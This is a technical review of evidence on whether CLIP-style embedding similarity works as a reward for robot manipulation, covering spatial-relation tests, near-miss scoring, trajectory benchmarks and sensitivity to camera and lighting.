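The wording of the captions does affect accuracy. Two versions of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, were tested on identifying which of two objects was behind the other. They averaged 52% with captions that used "behind", where guessing gives 50%, and 67% with captions that used "in the background". "Background" appears in 0.84% of LAION's captions, about four times as often as the study's twelve spatial phrases combined. The image embeddings therefore contained some information about depth that the captions with "behind" did not reveal.

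The 2023 scores are out of date for models that write answers. *SpaRE* (Ogezi and Shi, 2025) trained two such models on 3.4 million questions and answers about spatial relations, and reports gains of up to 49% on the furniture photographs. For *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025) took new photographs for 482 contrasting pairs, such as a beetroot in a bin and a beetroot next to one. Models that reason step by step before answering came close to a perfect score, but CLIP-type encoders, which similarity rewards use, were still at chance.

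### Two photographs, one caption

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou reused the furniture photographs to test ten encoders, including OpenAI's CLIP, CLIP-type models trained on other data, and three sizes of the newer SigLIP 2. Their left-right test used 206 photographs, two for each of 103 pairs of objects.

The test kept the caption fixed and compared the scores of two photographs, because an encoder choosing between captions may score one higher whatever the photograph shows. In some cases, caption choice was 99% accurate for one relation and 7% for the other. The average looks like guessing, but the encoder was giving nearly the same answer every time.

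Photo-pair ranking scores two photographs against one caption. For "the mug is to the left of the table", the photographs show the mug on the left and on the right. This resembles the task of a text-goal reward, which scores changing states against a fixed instruction. The correct photograph scored higher 50.2% of the time, averaged over the ten encoders.

In mirror ranking, an encoder ranks a photograph against its mirror image by how well each matches a caption. The encoder may score the original higher for reasons unrelated to the caption. DFN-B, for example, ranked the original first 63.1% of the time with the correct caption, but also 62.1% of the time with the opposite caption. With this bias subtracted, the ten encoders scored between 0.471 and 0.510, where 0.5 means the caption had no effect, and every confidence interval included 0.5.

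With one cup, one plate and a fixed camera, the success might score higher than the near-miss every time or lower every time, and an average near one half over 103 pairs of objects can't be used to predict which. Ranking also doesn't measure the size of the margin, so a success that scores 0.001 higher counts as much as one that scores 0.1 higher.

### Access failure: the caption misses what the embedding contains

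The encoders still represented the difference between left and right in these photographs, so the problem is an access failure. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained a linear probe on the part of the pooled embedding that mirroring reverses, and tested it on pairs of objects it had not seen. It was right 77% to 99% of the time, depending on the encoder. A probe on the whole pooled embedding was right 65% to 94% of the time.

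Poor caption wording does not seem to explain the low accuracy, which stayed between 48% and 56% across 22 pairs of ordinary phrasings. For every encoder, the direction from the "right" caption to the "left" caption was almost perpendicular to the direction that separates the photographs, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.079.

Text embeddings as a whole do vary along some useful directions. Within the 128 dimensions that hold about 85% of the variation among 20,000 captions, the best single direction reached 69% to 97% accuracy. But that direction is a mathematical mixture of captions, and a reward needs an actual sentence. A million captions built from templates were therefore searched for the best left-right pair. The pair was chosen on half of the objects and tested on the other half, with 65% accuracy as the bar for success. Nine encoders stayed near chance, with median accuracies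 between 49.0% and 55.8%.

The tenth, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-CLIP, reached a median of 67.8% over 20 splits of the objects. The winning caption begins "somewhat a picture of the the blanket lies on the left-hand side", which is not a natural way to write an instruction. A separate search that changed captions word by word found none that beat chance on the same encoder. It seems usable captions can exist but are rare and hard to find, at least for left and right.

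Their formula for predicting accuracy from the average margin and the scatter of the scores accounts for the exception. For ConvNeXt-CLIP, it predicts an accuracy of 0.515 with an ordinary phrasing (a margin of about 0.08 standard deviations) and 0.615 with the caption from the search (about 0.6 standard deviations). The observed accuracy of that fixed caption pair was 0.635. For left and right in general, the formula predicts 0.935 along the best possible direction (about three standard deviations), but the observed accuracy with captions on the same embeddings was 0.502.

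In the left-right photographs, the furniture stays in the middle of the frame and only the smaller object moves. The smaller object's side of the frame gives the right answer for 101 of the 102 pairs the researchers could check. As Mostajabdaveh and Zhou point out, the probe therefore shows that the embedding records where the mug is, but not that it relates the mug to the table. For a robot, the cup's position would be enough to tell which side of the plate it is on if the plate never moved, but not if the plate were somewhere else in each episode.

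### Pooling failure: the same two places, with the objects swapped

To remove that cue, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou made their own pictures. They cut two objects out of photographs, pasted them on a plain background, and rotated their arrangement around a fixed centre in steps of 90 degrees while keeping each object upright. Each of the 300 sets has four pictures, which show object A to the right of B, below it, to the left of it and above it. The left and right pictures use the same two positions and differ only in which object is in each.

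A linear probe on the pooled embedding could distinguish side by side from one above the other at least 99.8% of the time, but it could not tell which object was on which side, with accuracy between 46% and 59%. When choosing among all four relations, probes were right about half the time, as they would be if they identified the axis and guessed the order. Choosing the most similar caption was right 25% to 31% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Yet a fixed rule applied to the patch features of the same pictures was right 81% to 99% of the time. The researchers conclude that pooling discards the information.

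More flexible probes did no better, except for one that reached 61% on one encoder. Replacing the plain background with a blurred photograph in 207 of the sets left accuracy on the sides near chance, while the axis was still readable at least 88% of the time.

A more serious objection seems to be that the probe gets the picture's embedding but not the names of the objects. When a picture shows a dog on the left and a ball on the right, the correct answer is "left" if the dog is object A and "right" if the ball is, although the picture is the same. Unless the A objects have something in common that the B objects lack, even a perfect embedding would leave this probe at chance. Predicting the axis avoids this problem because two objects are side by side whichever one is A. The What's Up photographs also avoid it because A is always the small object and B is always the furniture. Unlike the probe,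 the rule that uses the patch features receives both names.

The researchers planted an artificial label in the embeddings, and their flexible probes recovered it. This does not rule out the objection, because the label did not depend on which object was A. A probe that also received the objects' names, or one trained on many pictures of the same two objects, would be a better test. Until someone runs such a test, pooling failure is less well established than access failure.

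The reported lengths also suggest that the pooled embedding changes when the objects trade places. Half the difference between the left and right pictures' embeddings has a length of 0.102 to 0.173, depending on the encoder. If the embeddings have length 1, the cosine similarity between them is about 0.94 to 0.98. The direction of the change may differ from one pair of objects to another.

These cosines are roughly what a goal-image reward would give. A goal image avoids the trouble with captions, but it leaves a very small margin between a correct layout and a reversed one. If the goal image shows the dog on the left, the picture with the dog and ball swapped scores 0.94 to 0.98, even though there is nothing else in the picture. For mirrored photographs, the reversed part has a length of only about 0.05, so a photograph and its mirror image have a cosine of about 0.995. A robot that built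 the mirror image of the layout it was meant to reproduce would therefore score higher than one that built the correct layout, if a change in lighting or camera position lowered the correct layout's score by more than 0.005.

Neither set of pictures resembles a robot's camera view, which usually has clutter and often an arm in it. The closest images in the study are 1,108 ordinary photographs with captions about left and right. The probe on the pooled embedding scored 47.5% to 52.7% on these, so the good results on clean two-object photographs did not carry over. The missing names could also explain this, since the object named first varies widely across the captions.

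### On, under and beside

Left and right are unusually hard, and a cup beside a plate is not really a left-right problem. The furniture photographs also show objects on and under a table, and the encoders did better on these. For all ten encoders, a single direction in the pooled embedding perfectly separated "on" from "under", again on new pairs of objects. Accuracy with captions ranged from 50.5% to 72.8%, so this is also an access failure, though only a partial one for some encoders. As with left and right, the embedding might separate the two relations by recording only the position of the smaller object.

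Part of the advantage might come from the training captions. Kamath and colleagues found "on top of" in about one in 7,500 LAION captions and "to the left of" in about one in 200,000. But the advantage does not extend to vertical relations in general. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also ranked ordinary photographs, drawn from a collection of 118,287, against others showing the same two kinds of object in the reverse arrangement. The correct photograph outscored 51.0% to 52.7% of its competitors for left and right, and 49.7% to 52.7% for above and below. "On" also implies that one thing supports another, which may give an encoder more cues than height in the picture does.

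Flipping photographs vertically is a poor substitute for using matched photographs, because an upside-down room looks odd regardless of the caption. One CLIP encoder scored the upright version higher 68.9% of the time with the correct caption and 66.0% of the time with the opposite caption.

For the misplaced cup, the relevant comparison is "on" against "beside". What's Up has the photographs for this, since every furniture set shows the same object on the table and to the left of it. However, the published scores cover only the choice among four captions and the pairs of opposites, on against under and left against right. Nobody has reported how often the mug on the table beats the mug next to it under the caption "a mug on a table". The 72.8% is for two positions that are further apart than a cup on a plate and a cup touching the plate's rim, so it may be too high for the misplaced cup.

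The beetroot pair from Hoehing and colleagues is closer to a robot's near-miss, because both photographs show the beetroot and the bin. But its second caption is "no beetroot in a bin", so an encoder could also fail by misreading the word "no".

### Encoders that did learn left from right

Yamamoto and colleagues got a much better result by training small encoders from scratch in an artificial world. Each picture is a row of ten pixels, and each object is a single pixel whose value indicates what kind of object it is. A typical caption is "17 is on the left of 19". In a typical run, the encoders saw 20 kinds of object alone but only 15 of them in pairs. They were then tested on pairs of the other five, where they had to rank the correct caption above every other caption, including the one with the objects reversed. Accuracy was high when training included enough kinds of object. In a version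 with pictures of four by four pixels, it was 98%.

They also found how the image encoder represents the order of the objects. A simplified version had four attention heads, the parts of the network that set how much each pixel contributes to the final embedding. In one head, the weight increased from left to right along the row, so the object further to the right contributed more. When the researchers removed this effect of position, accuracy dropped to about one half. The embedding still showed which two objects were present, but not their order. So a model that represents a picture with one vector can still learn the relation.

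The 24 larger models that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained on photographs may have stayed at chance partly because their training required the relation less often than training in the artificial world does. The artificial world has only 210 ordered pairs of objects, with ten pictures of each, and training uses batches of 50. By these numbers, about one in five two-object pictures shares its batch with its exact reverse, which would almost never happen with captions from the web. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because the reversed pictures that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou added to their batches did not help.

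The captions also differ. In Yamamoto and colleagues' main experiment, every two-object caption uses "on the left of", so the text encoder only has to register which object comes first. In the What's Up tests, the objects keep their order and "left" changes to "right". When Yamamoto and colleagues used both words, a one-layer text encoder failed to learn the relation, but a two-layer one succeeded. Real text encoders are much deeper, so depth alone probably isn't what limits them.

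The artificial captions are also never ambiguous, whereas in web captions "left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of a person in the picture. Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP further on four million web captions with spatial phrases, adding a copy of each caption with the opposite phrase. CLIP did not learn even this training data. The training loss stayed at about 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the copies, and CLIP scored the true and false captions about equally.

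The studies also differ in the pictures they used for testing. Yamamoto and colleagues tested their encoders on the same kind of picture they had trained them on. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained an existing CLIP model further on simple computer-rendered scenes, which it fitted almost perfectly. On the What's Up photographs, it scored 48.5%, compared with 50.5% before the extra training. The model may have memorised the scenes, or it may have learned a version of left and right that works only for pictures like them. In the second case, an encoder trained on pictures of one robot's workspace might do better there than its What's Up score would suggest. Neither study measured this.

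### Object states

These tests provide little evidence about whether an encoder can recognize conditions other than relative position, such as an open drawer or a block held in a gripper. The photographs of Hoehing and colleagues cover five categories, which are horizontal position, vertical position, depth, proximity and order. One caption places a crushed milk carton to the left of an intact one, but both cartons appear in both photographs, so detecting a crushed carton doesn't help an encoder tell the photographs apart.

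The closest evidence on object states is the colour test in What's Up, where the change affected one object's appearance and CLIP-type models matched the caption every time. Opening a drawer also changes how one object looks, so encoders might handle it better than left and right. But the colour edits were large and colour words are common, while a drawer open by two centimetres changes few pixels and few captions mention it. Holding is probably harder still to detect, because the image may not show whether the gripper is touching the object or hovering near it.

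Tong and colleagues started instead with what they call CLIP-blind pairs, which are images that CLIP embeds almost identically although people can see a clear difference. Such a pair is the worst case for a goal-image reward, because if one image is the goal, the other scores nearly as high. Their benchmark, MMVP, has only a few spatial questions and no separate group for them, as Hoehing and colleagues note. Because the pairs were chosen for being ones CLIP confuses, they show that such confusions exist but not how often a robot would encounter one.

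## Similarity scores measured on recorded trajectories

A recording of a robot at work contains hundreds of states in order, so researchers can score every frame and check whether the reward tracks progress on the task. Because no agent is trained on the score, these tests take little compute, but the recordings also contain no attempts to exploit it.

Most of the recordings show successful runs, which limits what can be learned from them. Every frame before the end of such a run shows an unfinished task, so any frame that scores higher than the finished state is a false positive by the ranking definition. A score that drops near the end is therefore evidence against a reward. A score that rises steadily is much weaker evidence in its favour, because it might rise just as high when the cup ends up beside the plate. A reward that simply counted frames would rise steadily on every run, whether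 it succeeded or failed.

### The Reward-Zero benchmark

*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) scored frames from six successful runs in ManiSkill, a robot simulator. Two runs show an arm opening a cabinet drawer. The other four each show a different task: a four-legged robot walking to a target, and an arm pushing a cube, inserting a peg into a hole, or stacking a red cube on a green one. The paper uses four frames from each run, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion, for a total of 24 frames and 18 steps between consecutive frames. Each task has a written description of its end state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open".

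Their score, which they call a potential, combines similarity to the goal text with a penalty for resembling the first frame $o_0$:

$$\Phi(o) = \alpha\cos\big(f(o),\,h(l)\big) - (1-\alpha)\cos\big(f(o),\,f(o_0)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.7$$

Both encoders come from the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. The penalty gives a low score to a scene in which nothing has happened yet.

In a slower method used for comparison, a vision-language model describes each frame in words and a text encoder compares the description with the goal. A step counts as progress if the score rises by more than 0.001.

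| Method | Steps scored as progress | Start-to-finish jumps detected | Fully monotonic runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with the penalty | 13 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions, goal given to the model | 12 of 18 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions, goal withheld | 12 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Descriptions listing only completed actions | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The descriptions also contained false positives. One described a peg lying on the table as "partially inserted". When prompted to list only completed actions, the model output "No actions completed" for every frame.

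CLIP beat the best descriptions by one step. If the steps were independent, guessing by coin flip would get 13 or more of 18 right about 5% of the time, so the result is probably better than chance, but not by much. The appendix describes the drawer and walking tasks as reliably monotonic, but those tasks account for three runs, and the results list only two fully monotonic runs in total.

The perfect score on start-to-finish jumps is partly due to the penalty. The first frame has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, so any visible change reduces the penalty and raises the potential. If the last frame has a similarity of 0.95 with the first, the penalty shrinks by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, fifteen times the threshold. The similarity to the goal text would have to fall by 0.02 to cancel this. A last frame with the cube knocked off the table could therefore count as progress too. The penalty also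 favors the six steps that begin at the first frame, and if all six counted as progress, only 7 of the other 12 did. The comparison does not include CLIP without the penalty, so it does not show how much the penalty contributes.

For a near-miss, the penalty can help or hurt. Let $m$ be the margin under the goal text alone, and let $c_m$ and $c_s$ be the similarities of the near-miss and the success to the first frame. The new margin is

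$$0.7\,m + 0.3\,(c_m - c_s)$$

If $m$ is 0.02, as in the earlier cup example, the near-miss scores higher than the success when its similarity to the first frame is lower by more than about 0.047. This might happen if the robot sets the cup beside the plate and also knocks over a bottle.

The full training reward adds a bonus that should switch on near completion, when the potential reaches about 0.7. But if CLIP's cosines between images and texts stay below about 0.4, as Hessel and colleagues found, the potential cannot exceed 0.28. The bonus would then stay close to zero unless something rescales the scores first.

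All 24 frames come from successful runs, so none shows an attempt that ended with the red cube lying beside the green one. The closest substitute is the step from 66% to 100%, which compares an almost finished state with a finished one. The published totals combine this step with the earlier, easier ones.

### A peg seven pixels wide

Scores spanned a smaller range on the tasks with small objects, which Zhang and colleagues partly attribute to resolution. ViT-B/32 divides its 224-pixel-wide input into patches 32 pixels wide. The peg is about 2 cm across, or about 7 pixels in the input, so it fits inside one patch.

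At that scale, a pixel covers about 3 mm and a patch about 9 cm. A spot of 7 by 7 pixels takes up 5% of its patch and 0.1% of the image. Pushing the peg in the last 3 mm moves it one pixel. Success can depend on that movement, because a plug can be close to its target and still not be in the socket, as Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Wish You Were Here*. The 3.5 mm audio jack in their experiments would be just over one pixel wide in this image.

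Even when the peg fits inside one patch, the patch's vector can depend on where in the patch the peg is, because the encoder computes the vector from all of the patch's pixels. But moving the peg within the patch changes the vector only slightly, and that change may be lost when the patch is combined with 48 others.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a finer encoder, such as ViT-B/16, whose patches are 16 pixels wide. The peg would fill about 19% of a patch instead of 5%, but it would still be 7 pixels wide because the input image stays the same size. Halving the distance to the camera would make it about 14 pixels wide and add detail. Neither change would help if the encoder already resolves the peg clearly but the score is insensitive to whether the peg is in the hole.

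### An expert pressing a button

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, plotted the plain CLIP score, without a penalty, along an expert's run in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. In the task they used, the arm presses a button from above. For comparison, they plotted the simulator's own reward, which tracks progress. The CLIP score fluctuated during the run and sometimes fell as the arm approached the button.

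Checking whether the score rises along the trajectory did find false positives here, since each fall means that a less finished state outscored a more finished one. One possible cause is that the arm covers the button as it presses down. This is one run of one task, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often.

The same plot includes LIV and FuRL, two methods that adapt the embeddings to robot tasks. Their scores stayed below zero for the whole run, which Zhou and colleagues take as an indication that images and instructions remain badly aligned. Whether scores are positive or negative does not matter for ranking, but negative scores could affect training if an episode ends on success, since an agent that collects negative rewards has a reason to finish early.

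Zhou and colleagues also compared images from five tasks (pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, pushing an object and opening a window) with the instructions for all five. Matching pairs of image and instruction should have scored highest, but their scores were only slightly higher than the rest.

This test should be easy because the scenes contain different objects. A model that can recognize a drawer and a window could pass it without detecting whether either is open. The poor result may therefore have less to do with near-misses than with the simulator's unfamiliar graphics or with camera angle, by which CLIP's embeddings of these tasks tend to group. The table also mixes comparisons between images with comparisons between instructions. An instruction that scores high with every image makes a whole column bright, but this doesn't harm a reward, which compares images under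 one instruction. The reward needs to differ between the open and the closed drawer in the same scene.

### Pairs altered so that the attempt fails

Huang and colleagues looked for two weaknesses of cosine similarity. They included failures made by altering recordings of successful runs or the accompanying instructions.

One weakness is state entanglement, where a trajectory scores high because it resembles the instruction in the embedding space, although it leads to a different state. The paper's example is "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which differ in one word but have very different results. The other weakness is composition insensitivity, where a trajectory scores high even though it leaves out part of the task or does the parts in the wrong order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine might get most of the reward just for picking up the tool. Both terms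 describe symptoms, and the cause could still be the image, the encoder or the score.

The recordings came from three games: Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft; Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs through rooms and collects keys; and a Minigrid task that requires visiting objects in a maze in a given order. Because these games look nothing like photographs, the researchers first fine-tuned CLIP and X-CLIP, a related model for video, on matching pairs of recordings and instructions. They used about 80,000 pairs for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

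They then compared the scores of matched pairs, mismatched pairs and altered pairs. Not every alteration produces a failed attempt:

| Alteration | What the model scores | Is it a failed attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | The run played backwards, with the original instruction | Usually |
| Negated | The original run, with "do not" added to the instruction | Only under the new instruction |
| Reordered | Two tasks in one order, with instructions in the other | Yes, if the order matters |
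| Truncated run | The first of two tasks, with instructions for both | Yes |
| Truncated instruction | Two tasks, with the instruction for the first only | Not necessarily |

In all three games, the altered pairs still got high scores. The charts don't give exact values, so it is hard to tell how far below the matched pairs they scored. The size of that gap matters because a dense reward should give some credit for a half-finished task.

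The truncated runs are the strongest evidence about near-misses, because agents do stop halfway. The negated instructions show that the model handles "not" badly, but they are the weakest evidence about near-misses, because a robot would seldom receive such an instruction and its recorded behaviour is the same as in the matched pair. With a truncated instruction, the agent carried out the instruction and then went on to something else, so a high score may be correct.

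A simple model shows how much credit a half-finished task could get. Suppose the embedding of a run points in the direction of $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the unit embeddings of its two parts, and the instruction for both parts points in the same direction. Reordering the parts changes nothing, so the wrong order gets the full score of 1. If the agent does only the first part, the score is

$$\cos(a,\, a+b) = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

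where $c$ is the cosine between $a$ and $b$. For unrelated parts this is 0.71. But two parts that take place in the same room share walls, floor and objects, and if that makes $c$ equal to 0.8, half the task earns 0.95. A real video encoder need not add up its parts in this way, though Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found compact embeddings largely insensitive to order.

Pixl2R, one of the two reward methods in the study, uses only the latest frame, so the order of earlier events cannot directly affect its score. Playing a run backwards makes it end on the starting scene instead of the finished state, much as in the open-drawer example. If the score stays high, the error is in how the model scores that scene, not in how it handles the order of events.

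The same kind of model can look reliable on ordinary test pairs. Huang and colleagues measured precision at a threshold meant to accept 90% of the true pairs. The CLIP-based models reached 0.98 in Crafter, 0.83 to 0.88 in Montezuma's Revenge and 0.70 to 0.73 in Minigrid. X-CLIP reached 0.80 in Montezuma's Revenge but only about 0.2 in the other two. These figures may be averages over instructions, because the F1 scores in the same table are lower than those calculated from the listed precision and recall.

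A reward model can have a precision of 0.98 and still score altered pairs highly. Ordinary wrong pairs combine a recording with an instruction for a different task, which usually involves different objects or places, while altered pairs keep most of these the same. High precision is therefore little evidence of how well the model handles near-misses unless the test set contains some.

### Distances to a goal image

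Researchers have run similar tests with goal images, and the early ones show why they stopped comparing raw pixels. In *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019) tracked a simulated ball that went around a wall and reached its goal after four seconds. The pixel distance stayed at the same noisy level until the ball was close to the goal. The researchers had also trained an embedding in the same environment so that the distance between two states would equal the number of steps between them. The embedding distance followed the number of steps remaining.

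*Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) reports that when the task is to move an object from one place to another, minimising the pixel distance to the goal image usually sends the robot straight to the destination without fetching the object. The arm covers many pixels, so moving it to its position in the goal image removes much of the difference.

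Distance in a learned embedding is not necessarily more reliable than pixel distance. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) compared pixel distance with distance in the embedding of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and learns to reconstruct them. A real robot had to arrange objects as shown in five example pictures. Neither distance captured the goal reliably, and the robot did much better with a learned goal classifier. The autoencoder may have done poorly because it has to reproduce everything in the picture, including the arm, whose position does not matter to the task.

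In a second comparison, a simulated gripper was trained to arrange a rope of pearls into a shape shown in five pictures, so the results depend on the training as well as the score. After training, the researchers measured how far the pearls were from their correct places, ignoring where on the table the rope lay. The median error over 30 tasks was 0.59 with the autoencoder distance, 0.54 with pixel distance and 0.27 with the goal classifier. With a reward computed from the pearls' true positions, it was 0.16.

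The learned embedding was thus no better than raw pixels, which did fairly well because the simulated images were clean and had a fixed background. The classifier had the advantage of training on successes and failures from other tasks. These examples varied the rope's colour and position, so the classifier could learn to ignore both, whereas changes in either affect the distance to a goal image. The classifier still made mistakes, and in most of the tasks that went badly, the agent had raised its score without forming the shape.

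Later encoders, including VIP, learned from video instead. Ma and colleagues tested VIP by counting bumps, the steps at which the distance to the goal grows. They compared it with CLIP, R3M (also trained on videos of people), and two general image encoders, ResNet50 and MoCo. VIP had the fewest bumps on videos of everyday human activity and the smoothest distance curves on every task in their real-robot recordings.

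*LIV* (2023) extends the idea to written goals. Distances in its embedding followed progress in robot videos, although it had not been trained on robots, and the distance curves were smoother for image goals than for written ones. CLIP's distances mostly did not follow progress. So training on the order of video frames appears to give a steadier reward than matching pictures with captions.

A smooth curve can still come from an inaccurate score, however. VIP's curves were smoother than the others on the human videos, even though some of those clips do not show a completed task. A robot that carries the cup smoothly to a spot beside the plate might also produce a curve with few bumps. If the goal image is the last frame of the same recording, the distance ends at zero whether or not the run succeeded.

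A test for near-misses requires a goal photograph from a different run. A successful run then ends at a nonzero embedding distance from the photograph, because the lighting, the arm and the exact position of the cup have changed. The test is whether a near-miss ends closer to the photograph than a success does.

*Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* used similarity to a goal to pick out states from a simulated kitchen. It reports a top-25 success rate, apparently the share of the 25 highest-scoring states that fulfilled the goal. CLIP's averages in the paper's tables include 15%, 18%, 25% and 77%. If the rate does mean that, most of the highest-scoring states in several tests were failures. The rates do not show how many of these failures were near-misses, and they depend on how many successful states there were to find.

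### Patch features and pooled embeddings

Comparing patch features instead of pooled embeddings might better separate near-misses from successes, since each patch vector describes one part of the scene. The evidence from robot tasks is indirect. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) includes results for DINO-WM, a system that predicts the features of future images and chooses actions whose outcome should match a goal image. On PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, it scored between 47 and 63 with a pooled vector and between 75 and 83 with patch features. The same planning method also did better with patch features on the task with a wall.

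Part of this gain may come from better predictions, because the system has to forecast the features as well as compare them. The results also count completed tasks and do not show how the similarity score for a block a centimetre out of place differs from the score for one in position.

Patch features can also give the wrong ranking if the reward weights every patch equally. Suppose the reward is the average cosine between corresponding patches of the current image and the goal image. With 49 patches, a near-miss with a cosine of 0 in one patch and 1 in the rest scores 48/49, or 0.98. A success in slightly dimmer light, with a cosine of 0.95 in every patch, scores only 0.95. The patch features contain the decisive difference, but averaging makes its effect on the score too small. A better reward would have to give more weight to the patches that show the cup and the plate.

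### Recordings of failed attempts

Some studies have scored genuine failures. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) compared its own trained reward model with RoboCLIP and LOReL, an earlier reward model, after training each further on Meta-World data. The paper's model separated successes from failures better than either, but the researchers judged this by eye from the curves and did not count errors.

Larger collections of failures are mostly used to test models trained specifically as rewards. *Dream2Reward* (2026) found in 400 real-robot recordings that progress scores often stayed high when a robot got close to finishing and then dropped the object or stalled. In *CriticHack* (2026), a trained model called Robometer gave attempts with the wrong object an average score of 0.701, higher than the 0.651 it gave real successes. It gave other failures only 0.137, so an average over all failures would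 have made it look accurate. These models do not rely on plain embedding similarity, so their errors cannot be used to estimate those of CLIP or VIP. However, scoring the final frames of *CriticHack*'s 6,340 successes and 3,636 wrong-object failures with a frozen encoder would provide the missing comparison without more robot time.

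## Tests that change viewpoint, lighting, background or distractors

In a recorded run, the image changes both because the task advances and because the robot arm, its shadow and sometimes the camera move. Researchers can separate these effects by leaving an object such as a cup in place and changing only the image, for example by moving the camera or dimming a lamp. The reward should then stay the same, or at least change by less than the difference in reward between a success and a near-miss.

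### Moving the camera

Zhou and colleagues used CLIP to embed images of five Meta-World tasks, each seen from three cameras. They plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map. The images grouped by camera instead of by task, so images of a door and a drawer from the same angle tended to be neighbours, while two views of the same door did not.

A goal photograph taken from a different angle is therefore a poor target. The map is weaker evidence about written goals, because images from two cameras could be far apart in the embedding space and still get the same score if the direction between them is perpendicular to the instruction. In a second test, Zhou and colleagues replayed an expert's run and switched the camera at random every five steps, and the similarity to the instruction swung drastically. The swings largely disappeared with an encoder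 they had retrained to ignore viewpoint, which suggests that the camera changes caused them.

A change of camera can also hide the difference between success and failure. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cube resting on another cube can look like a cube standing behind it. A gripper that moves along the camera's line of sight hardly seems to move.

Camera distance has a similar effect. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), a generative judge (a vision-language model that gives a verdict instead of comparing embeddings) decided whether statements about a scene were true. It made no mistakes with the nearer of two cameras, but did significantly worse with the farther one on whether the gripper was empty, whether it was holding something and whether a mug was full. The test used only five arrangements per camera, but the hovering gripper is the kind of near-miss that would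 be harder to judge from farther away.

Tu and colleagues measured how viewpoint affects Robometer, the trained reward model that estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1, after training it further on each task. For picking up a cube, its estimates for the same state still had a standard deviation of 0.041 to 0.057 across cameras, or about 5% of the whole task. Moving the cameras far outside the range of angles used in training roughly doubled the average error for pushing a cube (from 0.074 to 0.163) and inserting a peg (from 0.059 to 0.112), but not for picking up or stacking cubes.

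Adding a second camera does not necessarily help. Before the extra training, Robometer's best camera reached a correlation of 0.788 on the cube-picking task, but averaging its estimates with those from the worst camera reduced this to 0.434. The same can happen to a similarity reward. If one camera gives a margin of 0.02 and the other doesn't capture the difference, the average margin is 0.01, and the second camera adds its own fluctuations. Tu and colleagues had the model process both images together, which reduced the error by 41% to 69% compared with averaging. A plain cosine score can't do this, because it compares each image with the goal separately.

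### Lighting and other changes to the picture

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements. It alters videos of expert runs and records how much the reward changes for four reward models that learned from videos. None of these models compares an embedding with a goal, so the results indicate how large such effects can be, but not how large they are for CLIP or VIP. The paper's own model, DiTaR, is designed to separate changes that matter to the task from changes in appearance. The paper also tests videos with their sections shuffled, which keeps the individual images but puts the events in the wrong order.

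| Alteration | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved, simulation | 24.3% | 42.8% | 44.6% | 59.5% |
| Camera turned 8°, simulation | 28.3% | 44.7% | 40.9% | 55.0% |
| Heavy lighting change, simulation | 19.4% | 39.3% | 49.7% | 30.1% |
| Sections shuffled, simulation | −28.9% | +0.5% | −9.3% | −15.9% |
| Camera moved, real robot | 4.2% | 32.3% | 10.2% | 60.8% |
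| Camera turned 8°, real robot | 4.3% | 34.7% | 16.1% | 30.0% |
| Heavy lighting change, real robot | 1.6% | 21.0% | 29.5% | 10.2% |
| Sections shuffled, real robot | −7.0% | −1.6% | −11.8% | +19.1% |

The camera and lighting rows show only the size of the change in reward, which should be close to zero. Shuffling the events should lower the reward, and the shuffling rows also show the direction of the change. In simulation, turning the camera by 8° changed ReWiND's reward by 55%, while shuffling lowered it by 16%. On real videos, shuffling raised ReWiND's reward. Only DiTaR's reward changed more with shuffling than with every camera or lighting change, and in simulation the difference was tiny.

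However, a robot that narrowly fails by setting the cup down beside the plate still does everything in a plausible order, unlike a shuffled video. The percentages also do not show whether the reward shifted by the same amount throughout the run, which would be fairly harmless, or changed shape.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing a nuisance effect with the gap between success and failure. Its method estimates progress by matching short clips of a robot's run to a recording of a successful one. The researchers took one successful run of a real robot folding a shirt and edited the images to add glare, a green tint, a black box over part of the picture, or a perspective warp. In each case, the estimated progress stayed close to the ideal straight line.

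They also compared a successful and a failed run of cloth folding, giving each reward model one point whenever its progress estimate passed its previous maximum. With RARM, the failed run earned half as many points as the successful one, and the edits had little effect. With VIP, the failed run earned 82% as many. An edit that changed VIP's total by a fifth could erase that difference, but they did not test VIP on the edited images. These comparisons also rest on very few runs.

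There is less evidence on backgrounds and added objects. Yang and colleagues trained their real robots among clutter and under changing light, but they did not vary the clutter on its own.

### Realistic graphics

A simulator's graphics are also a nuisance factor. Rocamonde and colleagues could not train an agent on MountainCar with its default graphics. They then gave the mountain and the car realistic textures. When they also projected the image embedding towards the line between the goal and baseline descriptions, the reward rose smoothly towards the summit, and with strong projection its curve resembled the slope of the hill. Agents reached a 100% success rate at most projection strengths.

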